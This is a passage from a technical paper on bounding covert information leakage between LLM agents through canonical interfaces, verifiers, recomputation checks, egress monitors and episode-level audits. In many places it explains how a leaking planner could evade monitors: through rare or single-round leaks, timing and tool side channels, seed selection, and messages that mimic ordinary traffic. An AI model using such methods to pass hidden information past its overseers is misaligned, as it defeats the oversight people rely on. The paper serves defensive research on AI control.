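A few pairs are enough to tell apart the two planners in the 16-route example. If the auditor considers both planners equally likely and guesses "copying" whenever the symbol matches the private bit, one pair gives the right answer 75% of the time. With five pairs, the chance of error is below 2%. In the experiment, the monitor that had the true bits and knew the code separated both leaking planners from the honest one perfectly over groups of 16 messages.

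An auditor who doesn't know the code has to train decoders, as in trials with chosen secrets. If nothing leaks, scoring a given decoder on about 620 pairs gives an 80% chance of showing that its advantage is below 0.05. The messages alone would not support any such bound. In a log of 100,000 messages, the scored pairs make up less than 1% of the total, but training the decoder requires additional pairs.

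Spot checks can easily miss rare leaks. If the planner copies the private bit in 1% of messages and picks the symbol at random in the rest, 620 pairs will contain about six copied bits. The decoder's advantage is then 0.005, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 62,000 pairs.

The records should also come from a database that the planner can't alter, since a compromised planner could misreport what it read. The auditor should choose the messages at random after the planner has sent them, so that the planner can't behave differently when it expects a check. Because these private bits weren't assigned at random, the auditor also has to either compare only messages with the same authorised content or mix in test records that have randomly assigned bits and that the planner can't distinguish from real ones.

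If we had a complete and trusted set of pairs, each matching a private state with the messages sent, we could determine how much the messages alone reveal about the private state. We still could not determine what an executor that shares a key with the planner can learn from them.

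## Upper bounds that come from how the channel is built

Trials and spot checks measure how a planner used its freedom, but a designer can instead remove most of that freedom. Suppose a small program sits between the planner and the executor. It finds the route named in each message, discards the text and sends the executor the one standard sentence for that route. If it can't find a route, it sends a standard rejection. Such a program is a *canonical interface*, a filter that replaces each message with one of a fixed set of standard forms before the receiver sees it.

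With K standard forms, a message can carry at most log₂ K bits. Let F be the form that the executor receives. F can't reveal more about the private state S than the total uncertainty about F, which is highest when all K forms are equally likely:

I(S; F) ≤ H(F) ≤ log₂ K

This limit holds however the planner chooses its messages, so it applies even to the table planner, which trials could not expose. The agents can't exceed it by sharing a key, because a key can change what the forms mean to the executor but can't add new forms.

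Pandey and colleagues built a canonical interface for their 16 routes. Counting the rejection, a message can take 17 forms, so it can carry at most about 4.09 bits. A planner would need at least 32 messages to pass a 128-bit encryption key. But the limit does not protect a one-bit secret. A planner that ignored the faults, and used eight routes for customers with legal disputes and the other eight for everyone else, would reveal the private bit every time.

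### A tighter bound from routing errors

A planner that misused the routes in this way would send many faults to the wrong place, and an overseer can count those errors. Let A be the correct route, and let e be the probability that the executor receives any form other than the one for that route. For someone who knows the correct route, the uncertainty about F has two parts:

1. Is the form the correct one? The answer is "no" with probability e, so this uncertainty is h(e), the entropy of a yes-or-no variable.
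2. If the form is wrong, which one is it? There are K − 1 other forms, so this adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits, but only in a fraction e of messages.

The leakage beyond the authorised content can't exceed the sum:

I(S; F | A) ≤ H(F | A) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1)

This bound covers the whole private state. A tighter one applies to a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route. A decoder that always received the correct form would learn nothing about the bit and would guess it correctly half the time. Giving the decoder the actual forms can change its guess only when the form is wrong, so its success rate is at most 1/2 + e. Leakage about a fair bit is at most twice the best decoder's advantage over chance, which gives a bound of 2e.

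In the experiment, the first leaking planner sent 115 of 8,192 faults to the wrong route or had them rejected, so e was about 1.4%. This makes the first bound 0.107 + 0.014 × 4, or about 0.163 bits, and the second 0.028 bits. Allowing for sampling error in e raises the second bound to 0.033 bits with 95% confidence.

| Share of wrong forms, e | Bound for the whole private state | Bound for one fair bit |
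|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.015 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 0.5% | 0.065 bits | 0.010 bits |
| 1.4% | 0.163 bits | 0.028 bits |
| 5% | 0.486 bits | 0.100 bits |

Without the interface, a decoder recovered the private bit from every one of this planner's messages. With it, the same decoder was right 49.95% of the time, and the bound shows that no decoder, even one with a key, could have been right more than 51.4% of the time on those messages.

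Measuring e is also much easier than measuring leakage directly. The tester needs to know the correct route for each fault, but doesn't need the private bit or a decoder. If 600 messages contain no wrong forms, the rule of three puts e below 0.5% with 95% confidence, which limits the leakage of a fair bit to 0.01 bits. Reaching the same limit by scoring a decoder takes about 62,000 trials, and the result holds only if no better decoder exists.

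The measured e describes the planner's behavior during the test. If the planner misroutes more faults after deployment, e rises, and so does the bound. To leak a fair bit (one equally likely to be 0 or 1) in full, the planner would have to get at least half of its routes wrong, which people would probably notice. Smaller increases could go unnoticed unless someone keeps checking routes against trusted records. Those checks can cover only a sample of routes, since a company that could work out every correct route by other means wouldn't need the planner.

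### When the task allows several answers

The tighter bound requires the task to dictate a single form, and many tasks don't. If two repair plans are equally good, the planner can let the private bit decide between them. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) gives a theorem for this case. If M plans are acceptable, and the agents can use each one to stand for a different, equally likely secret with almost no errors, the choice carries about log₂ M bits.

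Tailor presents log₂ M as a lower limit on the leak. It is also the upper limit, because a choice among M options has at most log₂ M bits of entropy. The leak therefore equals log₂ M if the receiver makes no errors, and slightly less if it makes a few.

The bound for a canonical interface extends to this case. If every fault has M acceptable forms and e is now the probability of an unacceptable one, the leakage is at most

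h(e) + (1 − e) · log₂ M + e · log₂(K − M)

The number of acceptable forms per fault affects the bound far more than K, the total number of forms. With e at 1.4% and one acceptable form per fault, increasing K from 17 to 1,001 raises the bound from 0.163 to only 0.246 bits. Keeping K at 17 but accepting two forms per fault raises it to about 1.15 bits, which is more than the one private bit.

In Tailor's remedy, a public tie-break, the software picks among the acceptable plans by a fixed rule or a public random number and rejects any message that doesn't follow the pick. Someone other than the planner has to decide which plans are acceptable, or the planner could pass information through the list of candidates.

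### The verifier-bound protocol

Tailor builds these restrictions into a protocol for messages with more parts than a route. Each message travels in an envelope with its metadata, tool calls, timing fields and, where the designers include them, actions on the outside world. A small program called a verifier admits the envelope only if it passes six checks:

| Check | What the verifier confirms |
|---|---|
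| Policy | The sender used the agreed version of the rules |
| Seed | Random choices came from the public schedule, so the sender could not redraw them until one suited it |
| Chain | The envelope follows from the last admitted one, with nothing altered or reordered |
| Content | The content fits a fixed list of permitted fields and values |
| Canonical form | Field order, number formats and tool arguments are in the standard form |
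| Proof | A cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation ties the envelope to the required steps |

An envelope that fails any check never reaches the other agent, whereas monitoring may flag a message only after the receiver has read it.

For a single message, Tailor's bound is

leakage ≤ leakage through the permitted content + residual budget

The residual budget is an allowance for channels that the checks don't fully close, which Tailor groups into timing, tools, tokenization and the environment. In the proof, the task information, the public random numbers, the permitted content and a leftover variable U determine everything in an admitted envelope, so the envelope can't reveal more than the content and U together. That total is what the content reveals plus what U adds, and Tailor assumes that U adds no more than the residual budget.

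The third step assumes that the designer's declared numbers are correct, which is the hardest part to establish. If a designer declares 0.01 bits for timing and the timing carries 3 bits, the inequality fails, and none of the six checks would reveal this. The theorem is still useful because applying it requires the designer to list the open channels and put a number on each. The evidence for those numbers must come from elsewhere, such as a count of the distinct times at which a message can arrive.

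The first term also needs evidence. It would be zero if the task information and the public random numbers alone determined the content. If the planner still chooses among acceptable plans, the log₂ M result applies.

In Tailor's tests of the protocol on synthetic tasks with every check enforced, the largest decoder advantage was 0.0000 and a stand-in for mutual information was 0.0636 bits. Both numbers can be right, since weak evidence may not change a decoder's best guess and small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. The decoder advantage applies only to the decoders tried, so it is not an upper bound, although Tailor describes it as "bounded at 0.0000".

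Other results were less reassuring. In broader tests with open-weight models, the decoder advantage was 0.02 for summarisation but 0.35 for both planning and negotiation. Tailor links the higher figure to the larger number of acceptable choices in such tasks. In a test against an adaptive attacker, the advantage stayed at or below 0.05, but the worst-case estimate of leakage was 2.585 bits, the amount carried by a free choice among six options.

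Tailor also compared simpler treatments of the messages:

| Treatment | Average decoder advantage | Average utility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.705 |
| Logging for later audit | 0.315 | 0.705 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 0.704 |
| Sanitising | 0.181 | 0.800 |
| Fixed fields and values | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Paraphrasing removed less than a quarter of the decoder's advantage, while fixed fields removed all of it and improved performance. Because fixed fields alone reduce the advantage to zero, these results can't measure what the proofs add. The proofs are meant to stop a sender from bypassing the rules by tampering with its software.

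That protection is slow. The median turn took 27.5 seconds when every message needed a proof. When only about one turn in six needed one, the other turns took about a third of a millisecond each. But a sender that can predict which turns need a proof can tamper on the others.

### Recomputing what the model should have written

Fixed fields don't suit agents that have to write free text, but a sender can also be restricted by checking that its text is what the model would have produced anyway. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues developed this method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) to stop an attacker who controls a company's servers from smuggling out a model's weights (the numbers that define it) inside ordinary responses.

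A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a number called a seed. The same model with the same prompt and seed should therefore write the same text. In practice, rounding differences between runs occasionally change a token. The method allows for this as follows:

1. A trusted log records every prompt, response and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of responses that the attacker can't predict.
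3. For each position in a response, the server calculates which tokens an honest run could have produced, given the text so far.
4. The server flags tokens outside that set.

If the server would accept nₜ tokens at position t, an attacker who wants to avoid a flag can convey at most log₂ nₜ bits there. Over the whole response, the limit is

log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + log₂ n₃ + …

A position with only one acceptable token adds nothing to the upper bound. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. The check also takes less computing time than generating the text, because the server can process all positions of a finished response in one pass.

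The researchers tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the method cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the original amount, so a one-day theft would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the matching false-alarm rate as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² per cent in another, a hundredfold difference that would matter when checking millions of responses. The researchers also warn that an attacker might find prompts with more undetermined positions than ordinary conversations have.

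The remaining freedom in choosing tokens is still large for agents that might pass on a single private bit. If 2% of positions allow two tokens each, a 500-token message can carry about 10 bits. This is negligible for someone stealing a terabyte of weights, but ten times the size of the secret in the routing example.

A bigger limitation is that recomputation detects tampering with the model's output but not leaks by the model itself. If the planner's model tends to write more formally about customers with legal disputes, rerunning it will produce the same formal message and the check will pass. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude leaks that are the model's intended behaviour. The method is better suited to planners like those in Pandey and colleagues' experiment, where the leak was in the software around an ordinary model. Even then, someone other than the sender has to supply the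 seed. A sender that could choose among eight seeds could choose among up to eight messages that pass the check, and so leak up to 3 bits.

### A monitor with zero measured capacity

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) takes a third approach, using a monitor that cleans free text, images and audio as they leave an agent. The ten stages for text remove invisible characters, put the fields of structured data in a fixed order, replace synonyms with one standard word, and limit when and how often the agent can send. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, tested the monitor against 15 encoders (programs that hide bits in a message), each with a matching decoder.

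The test measures "residual capacity", the mutual information between the bits an encoder hid and the bits its decoder recovered. With every stage on, residual capacity fell to zero for 14 of the 15 encoders. In the default setting, which only logs some kinds of suspicious text, it fell by an average of 60.2% for text, and four of the text encoders still delivered all their hidden bits.

A residual capacity of zero means only that particular decoders recovered nothing from particular encoders, so it is not an upper bound on leakage. In Metere's image tests, under one setting of the monitor, a decoder that read the lowest binary digit of each pixel value did no better than guessing, so the measured capacity was zero. A decoder that read the next digit still recovered every bit. The default setting stops both decoders, but Metere acknowledges that using the third-lowest digit would still work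 and accepts this because removing more digits would visibly damage the images.

Some of the monitor's stages give upper bounds, though each covers only one feature. The fields of a five-field record can appear in 120 orders, which could carry up to 6.9 bits. The monitor sorts the fields into one fixed order, so their order carries nothing, regardless of the encoder. The monitor also rounds the average brightness of each image to one of eight levels, which limits that feature to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image. The brightness encoder was the only one that did not reach zero, but the 3-bit limit is stronger evidence than most of the zeros because it also holds for untried encoders.

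These bounds on individual features don't add up to a bound on the whole message, because free text has features that no stage puts into a fixed form. A canonical interface avoids the problem by discarding the original text and writing a new message.

### Routes outside the message

These bounds cover only what passes through the checked channel, not everything else the executor can observe. If the executor can tell in which second of a minute a message arrived, timing alone can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, which is more than the 4.09 bits the canonical interface allows. A shared one-kilobyte file can carry 8,192 bits.

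A designer can bound timing in the same way as text, by counting the distinguishable options. If the interface delivers messages only at fixed times, the exact moment the planner finishes no longer matters. When Metere only rounded sending times, about a fifth of the timing channel remained. Releasing messages at a constant rate brought the measured capacity to zero, but it delays messages, so this option is off by default in the monitor.

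Metere notes that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. For the routing interface, silence would be an eighteenth form. The interface can remove this form by sending the standard rejection if no message arrives by the deadline. The executor then can't distinguish silence from a message that the interface couldn't read, and the overseer can count both as wrong forms in e.

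Tools need the same treatment. If the planner and the executor can both search a database, edit a calendar or call the same web service, one can leave a trace there that the other finds. Tailor includes tool calls in the envelope so that the verifier can check them, but names environment channels that aren't fully closed as one of two persistent weak points. Metere's text monitor doesn't cover structured blocks or metadata around a message, so those need separate checks. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker has no side channels.

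Keeping the agents' files and memory separate is usually easier than counting how much information they could pass through shared ones. The executor can run in an environment that contains only its own tools and the output of the interface, and the designer can reset that environment between tasks. The designer then has to list everything the executor can open, instead of every possible channel as in Lampson's problem. This list is shorter but still has to be complete. Testers can check the separation by putting a known secret in the planner's environment and searching for it in the executor's, but this can only find paths that someone thought to examine.

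### What tight bounds cost

The log₂ K limit rises quickly once agents need to say more:

| What the planner may send | Possible forms | Limit per message |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 routes, or a rejection | 17 | 4.1 bits |
| Three fields with ten options each | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Twenty words from a list of 1,000 | 10⁶⁰ | 199 bits |

As Schroeder de Witt points out, a useful channel can't have zero capacity. A planner that could send only one form couldn't tell the executor anything. Leakage beyond the authorised content can still approach zero, as the bound with e shows, but only for tasks where each situation has one right answer and someone can check it.

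In the routing experiment, the interface left the executor's decision unchanged in all 57,344 comparisons. Pandey and colleagues had designed it to do so, because their executor read only the fault type and severity. The interface discarded the planner's one-sentence summaries. An LLM executor that needed those summaries to choose a repair would have performed worse, and the researchers say their bound does not cover receivers that need free text.

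A company could keep the summaries by sending them to a log that people can read but the executor can't. The log would help with oversight but not with the repair. If the executor needs some of the information, the designer can turn it into another fixed field, such as the name of the failed part, and the bound stays tight as long as each fault has one correct entry. A fault that nobody foresaw has no correct entry, so the planner has to send a rejection and leave the case to a person.

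## How small leaks add up over long episodes

Most of the bounds so far apply to a single message, but agents may exchange thousands in one episode. A planner that leaks a hundredth of a bit per message can still give away a large secret or make the executor almost certain of a small one. How quickly this happens depends on how much each message reveals to an executor that remembers all the earlier ones.

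### The chain rule

For two messages, M₁ and M₂, the leakage is the fall in uncertainty about the private state S once the executor has both:

I(S; M₁, M₂ | A) = H(S | A) − H(S | M₁, M₂, A)

A now stands for the authorised content of the whole episode. Subtracting and adding H(S | M₁, A), the uncertainty after the first message, splits the fall into two parts:

I(S; M₁, M₂ | A) = I(S; M₁ | A) + I(S; M₂ | M₁, A)

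The second part is what M₂ reveals to someone who has already read M₁. Repeating the step for T messages gives one such term per message, which is the *chain rule* for mutual information. If bₜ is an upper limit on what message t adds to the messages before it, then

total leakage ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_T

The total also can't exceed H(S | A), because messages can't reveal more about S than was still unknown given A. A planner that repeats the same private bit in each of a million messages leaks only 1 bit in total.

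Tailor proves the same rule for messages that the verifier-bound protocol admits. The rule holds even if the agents adapt to each other, provided that each limit is conditional on the history. That history must include the executor's replies, since the planner may choose its next message in response to them.

In the routing experiment, the canonical interface limited leakage about a fair private bit to 0.028 bits per message. Suppose 1,000 messages each concern a different customer, and each customer has an independent fair bit. Together the messages can leak at most 28 bits, which is enough to single out one item in about 268 million (2²⁸).

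If the planner instead holds one large secret, such as an encryption key, the limit for the whole private state applies, which is 0.163 bits per message. That allows 163 bits over 1,000 messages, and would allow a 128-bit key to leak in about 790. Allowances for other channels add up in the same way. If a designer allows 0.01 bits per message for timing, the total over 1,000 messages is 10 bits.

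### When every message hints at the same bit

A small secret can leak through repetition. Suppose each message lets the executor guess the same private bit with 51% accuracy, and the errors are independent. The executor makes one guess per message and takes the majority. With n messages and a decoder advantage e, the number of correct guesses averages n/2 + n · e, with a standard deviation of about √n / 2. The majority is therefore right with probability

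Φ(2e · √n)

where Φ(x) is again the share of a bell curve below x.

| Messages | Majority is right | Sum of the single-message leakages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.0003 bits |
| 100 | 58% | 0.03 bits |
| 1,000 | 74% | 0.29 bits |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2.9 bits, so the 1-bit ceiling applies |

A test can easily miss a leak this small. If a tester scores the same decoder on 10,000 isolated messages, each with its own coin flip, a one-sided 5% test detects the 51% accuracy only about 64% of the time. An executor that receives 10,000 messages about the same bit recovers it 98% of the time. The executor does better because it already knows the code and only has to choose between 0 and 1, whereas the tester has to decide whether any leak exists.

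However, the errors may not be independent. If the planner picks a tone at the start of an episode and keeps it, every message may repeat the same wrong hint. With a correlation of only 0.01 between guesses, 10,000 messages give about as much information as 99 independent ones, and the majority guess is right about 58% of the time. A tester can't assume this correlation without measuring it, because a developer could remove it by changing how the planner starts each message.

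### Why bounds from isolated rounds can fail

The chain rule needs limits that are conditional on the history, which tests of isolated messages don't provide. Suppose the first message contains a random symbol, 0 or 1, and the second contains a symbol that matches the first when the private bit is 0 and differs when it is 1. Each symbol on its own is a fair coin flip whatever the private bit, so each message leaks 0 bits in isolation, but the two together reveal the private bit. The conditional limit for the second message is therefore 1 bit, which a tester who scored decoders only on single messages would miss.

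Bounds from a passive audit can fail for a related reason. In the earlier example, the planner uses phrase A in two-thirds of its messages and phrase B in the rest, and each fault has a fair private bit. An auditor who sees only how often each phrase occurs can't rule out a leak of up to 0.459 bits in one round. Pandey and colleagues calculate that two independent rounds allow up to 1.394 bits, about three times the single-round limit rather than double.

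The following joint probabilities, in thirty-sixths, produce that leak:

| Private bits of the two faults | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

The totals are exactly what two independent choices of phrase would produce, so the auditor notices nothing. But the sequence A, B always means that the private bits are 1 and 0, and B, A always means that both are 1. With one message, phrase A has to stand for both values of the bit to match the auditor's totals. With two messages, the four sequences can be matched to the four pairs of bits with less overlap.

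This planner has to read both records before it writes anything, because its first phrase depends partly on the second bit. That is realistic if faults arrive in batches. For a planner that can't read ahead, Pandey and colleagues put the maximum at 1.099 bits. The first message then carries 0.459 bits. The second adds 0.640, more than the first, because it can also reveal what the first message left uncertain about the first bit.

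The chain rule still holds, but each term has to cover the private bits of every round, not just the current one. The total still can't exceed 0.918 bits per round, the entropy of a choice between two phrases used two-thirds and one-third of the time. Multiplying the single-round figure by the number of rounds could therefore understate the possible leak by up to a factor of two.

An auditor can also miss a visible change by checking one round at a time. Suppose the symbols sent in two rounds are independent coin flips under the approved planner but always equal under the deployed one. Each symbol is still 0 half the time, so each round looks normal on its own. An auditor who compares the two symbols will soon notice that they always match. Pandey and colleagues conclude that when agents have memory or secrets persist, an audit has to consider the distribution of whole transcripts.

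Isolated tests also miss behaviour that appears only late in an episode. A planner might write standard messages at first and drift into a looser style after several hundred turns, or it might respond to a phrase that the executor never uses in a short test.

### The cost of testing a per-message budget

Suppose an overseer allows 1 bit of leakage over 1,000 messages, or 0.001 bits per message if divided equally. Leakage about a uniformly random bit can be as high as twice the best decoder's advantage over random guessing. The tester therefore has to show that this advantage is below 0.0005, which takes about 6 million trials.

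Far fewer trials are needed if the tester knows that each message acts as a *symmetric binary channel*, which flips the private bit with a fixed probability and reveals nothing else. Every message is then equally weak evidence, and the leakage is about 2.9 times the square of the advantage. The allowed advantage rises to 0.0186, so about 4,500 trials are enough.

| Budget for 1,000 messages | Budget per message | Trials, no assumption about the spread | Trials, symmetric binary channel |
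|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.001 bits | 6.2 million | 4,500 |
| 0.1 bits | 0.0001 bits | 620 million | 45,000 |
| 0.01 bits | 0.00001 bits | 62 billion | 450,000 |

The assumption in the last column would have to be justified by the channel's design, because a success rate alone can't justify it. For example, trusted software could add random errors to a single permitted symbol. All these figures also depend on the tested decoder being about as good as the best one.

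A budget of 1 bit offers no protection if the episode involves only one private bit. Even under the symmetric assumption, an executor can recover that bit 88% of the time from 1,000 independent messages that each leak 0.001 bits about it. The budget has to be well below the entropy of the secret.

### Testing whole episodes

The tester can instead treat the episode as a single trial. The tester flips one coin, uses the result as the private bit throughout, and has the decoder read the entire transcript before making one guess. The limit of twice the advantage then applies directly to the total leakage, no matter how the messages depend on each other.

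To hold the total to 0.1 bits, the tester has to show an advantage below 0.05. That takes about 620 episodes, or 620,000 messages. Testing messages in isolation would take 620 million for the same budget. For episodes of T messages, testing whole episodes takes 1/T as many messages as testing them in isolation, because the tester doesn't have to divide the budget among the messages.

The difficulty moves to the decoder, which has to find a pattern that may be spread over 1,000 messages and has far fewer labelled examples to learn from. Long transcripts almost never repeat, so counting how often each one occurs doesn't work. A suitable positive control is a planner that copies the private bit into the extra symbol in 4 of its 1,000 messages and picks the symbol at random in the rest. A decoder that takes the majority of the symbols is then right about 55% of the time. A second control should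 use the matching symbols described above, since a majority vote can't detect them.

A canonical interface reduces the testing needed. If the correct routes reveal nothing about the private bit, a decoder can beat chance only in episodes where the executor receives at least one wrong form. If 60 test episodes contain no wrong forms, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most 5% of episodes contain any. Total leakage about a fair private bit is then at most 0.1 bits, whichever decoder is used. This test takes 60,000 messages instead of 620,000.

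### Longer records also help a detector

A long episode gives the executor more evidence about the secret, but it also gives an overseer more evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the approved planner uses phrases A and B equally often. A sender changes a share δ of all messages from B to A, so that A appears with probability 1/2 + δ. For small δ, the divergence from ordinary messages is about 2δ² per message. Putting this into the earlier limit on detectors gives

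detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ δ · √n

A sender that wants to keep this difference below 0.1 has to reduce δ as the record grows:

| Messages | Share the sender can alter | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 100 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 |

If the sender kept altering 0.1% of messages, the surplus of A would grow in proportion to the number of messages, n, while the random variation would grow only with √n. Over 100 million messages, the surplus would be 20 standard deviations, so counting phrases would expose it.

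Under the square root law that Barni and colleagues describe for imperfect hiding, the hidden payload per message tends to zero as the number of messages grows. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) calls this zero-rate steganography. How fast the total payload grows depends on the setting. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender can safely alter about √n of n symbols, but these can hide about √n · log n bits when there is no noise. The extra bits are possible because the choice of which symbols to alter can also carry information.

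Under the square-root law, the amount a sender can deliberately leak without being caught grows with the square root of the number of messages. If a sender can hide 10 bits in 100 messages, it can hide about 1,000 bits in a million messages, rather than the 100,000 that linear growth would allow. This slower growth would help protect a terabyte of model weights, but it would not prevent the leak of one private bit.

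### When the square-root law fails

The law doesn't restrict a sender whose messages match ordinary ones exactly, so its payload can grow in proportion to the number of messages. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* notes that such growth is possible even when the observer knows the ordinary distribution exactly, because the sender can write the messages itself. A sender that starts with an inaccurate model of ordinary messages may be able to improve it. *Hiding Information in Noise* describes a sender that learns from a growing supply of ordinary material until its output matches.

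*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about the law, because its proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions and other models allow payload to grow linearly. It attributes the disagreement to different views of which hiding methods are realistic. Linear growth is a serious possibility for language models, because the distribution-preserving planner in the routing experiment came close to matching ordinary messages.

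Repetition can expose even that planner. If it encodes the same private bit in every round, the decoded symbols always agree, whereas an honest planner's symbols agree only about half the time. Pandey and colleagues point out that a monitor that has the decoder would detect this within a few rounds. But the planner needs only one round to leak one bit. If it behaves honestly in the other rounds, and honest messages carry no information about the bit, the transcript can remain statistically normal.

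The law also depends on detection, so it doesn't limit a sender if the overseer checks each message separately and never combines the results. It does little to limit accidental leaks either. A planner that writes more formally about customers with legal disputes isn't trying to avoid detection, so its leak can keep growing until someone looks for it. An overseer who relies on the law as an upper limit therefore needs evidence that the sender can't make its messages match ordinary ones and that a working monitor reads the whole record.

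### Secrets that pass through a chain of agents

Many systems pass a task along a chain of agents. One interprets the request, the next works on it, and others revise or check the result. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (March 2026), Asif and Mohammadi Amiri asked how much the final output reveals about the secrets of every agent in such a chain.

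In their model, agent i has its own secret Sᵢ and sends an output Oᵢ that depends on the previous agent's output, public inputs and Sᵢ. The secrets are independent of each other. If each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about its own agent's secret, they prove that

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2ᴺ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ᴺ⁻²ε₂ + … + ε_N

The limit on leakage more than doubles with every added agent. With ten agents and 0.01 bits of leakage each, the limit is 10.23 bits. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage amplifies along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

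The inequality is valid, but the doubling comes from the proof, which counts the leakage from earlier agents again at each step. Separating the last agent first avoids this. Let L_N be the total for N agents. The chain rule gives

L_N = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N₋₁ | S_N)

The first term is at most ε_N. The second is what the final output reveals about the earlier secrets. The last agent knows about those secrets only through the output it received, so it can't pass on more than L_N₋₁. Therefore

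L_N ≤ ε_N + L_N₋₁ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N

For the ten agents, the limit falls from 10.23 bits to 0.1 bits. Every agent has the same weight in this sum, so there is no mathematical reason to expect early agents to account for most of the total. Relaying can only preserve or lose information about an early secret.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested chains of two to five language models on medical and financial questions. With LLaMA-7B on the medical questions, average estimated mutual information rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They take this as support for the amplification theorem, but the figure averages how much each agent's output reveals about its own secret, which is an input to the theorem, rather than measuring leakage in the final output. The result suggests that individual agents leaked more in longer chains, which is a good reason to measure each agent in the chain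 where it will work. Length may not be the cause, though, because the added agents also had different jobs.

The agents were then trained with a penalty on the estimated leakage. For the five-agent chain, the average estimate fell from 1.05 to 0.14. A separate attacker that tried to infer the secrets succeeded 30% of the time instead of 79%, while success on harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%. The attacker's results are stronger evidence because the penalty used the same kind of estimate as the measurement, and agents can learn to lower an estimate without lowering the leak by as much. The estimator also uses a lower bound for mutual information, so its output can't serve as the εᵢ in either inequality.

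### Shared memory

The simple sum applies to an observer who sees only the final output. An agent that can read every intermediate output, such as one with access to shared memory, may learn more. For example, the first agent might write a random symbol, and the second agent might then write a symbol that matches it or differs from it, depending on the second agent's secret. Each output alone reveals nothing about its own agent's secret, so every εᵢ is zero, but the two together reveal the second agent's secret completely. Limits for shared memory therefore have to be conditional on everything else the agent reading it can see.

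Shared memory also gives plain disclosures more chances to spread. *PRISM* (2026) studies chains in which every agent adds its text to a common context that the later agents read. If a secret enters that context and each of the next k agents has at least a probability δ of repeating it, the probability that at least one does is at least

1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ

If each agent independently has a 2% chance of repeating a secret, the chance that at least one does is 18% after 10 agents and 64% after 50. The true figure may be higher, because each repetition adds another copy for later agents to find. In tests with one to four agents, the share of tasks that leaked a secret rose with every added agent.

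*PRISM* counts a leak when the secret appears in the final output. A stricter measure covers everything an executor can observe, so it counts a leak as soon as the secret enters a context the executor can read, even if no agent repeats it. Filtering the final output would then keep the secret from the outside user but not from the executor.

Over a long episode, a shared store can pass along more information than it holds at once. A one-byte status field holds 8 bits at a time, but a planner that rewrites it 1,000 times can send 8,000 bits to an executor that reads every version. A designer has to consider how many times the store is read as well as its size.

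### Rate limits and resets

The simplest way to reduce the sum in the chain rule is to allow fewer messages. If the interface permits at most 100 messages per episode and each can leak at most 0.028 bits about a fresh private bit, the total is at most 2.8 bits. The limit has to apply to the combined messages of all agents that can reach the same receiver. Separate limits on each server would barely slow the attacker in an example from Rinberg and colleagues, who takes over 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of a model's weights.

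Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks by speed. The fastest leaks finish before anyone can intervene. Leaks that take days or weeks give a response team time to act, and those that take months or years may finish only after the model has lost its value. Slowing a leak therefore helps most when the secret is large or loses value over time.

A company can replace some small secrets before much of them leaks. At 100 messages a day and 0.163 bits per message, a planner could leak a 128-bit key in about eight days. If the company replaces the key daily, each key leaks at most about 16 bits, which leaves an average of at least about 112 bits of uncertainty. The company can't replace the fact that a customer is suing it, so that secret needs a limit on total leakage for as long as it remains sensitive.

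Resetting the executor between episodes stops it from combining old messages with new ones. With the 51% hints from earlier, an executor that remembers ten episodes of 1,000 messages each recovers the private bit 98% of the time, while one that forgets after each episode recovers it 74% of the time. The reset has to clear everything that could carry earlier messages forward, including the executor's own notes, caches and files. Even after resets, someone else who keeps the logs of all ten episodes can take the majority of the 10,000 hints, so the budget for that person has to cover all ten episodes.

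## Leakage bounds as premises in safety cases

A limit on leakage per episode is useful to an overseer mainly because it can help them decide whether to deploy the agents. One way to decide is with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A leakage bound can be one premise of such an argument, but the argument also needs several others, most of which are harder to support.

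### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. In the routing example, the evidence might be that 600 messages contained no wrong forms. The claim might be that each message leaks at most 0.01 bits about a fair private bit. The argument is the derivation of the claim from the evidence, along with its assumptions, such as that the planner will behave in use as it did in the test.

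*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six industries in the UK use safety cases. The developer writes the case, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, assesses it. Developers often draw the case as a flow chart that splits the main claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one.

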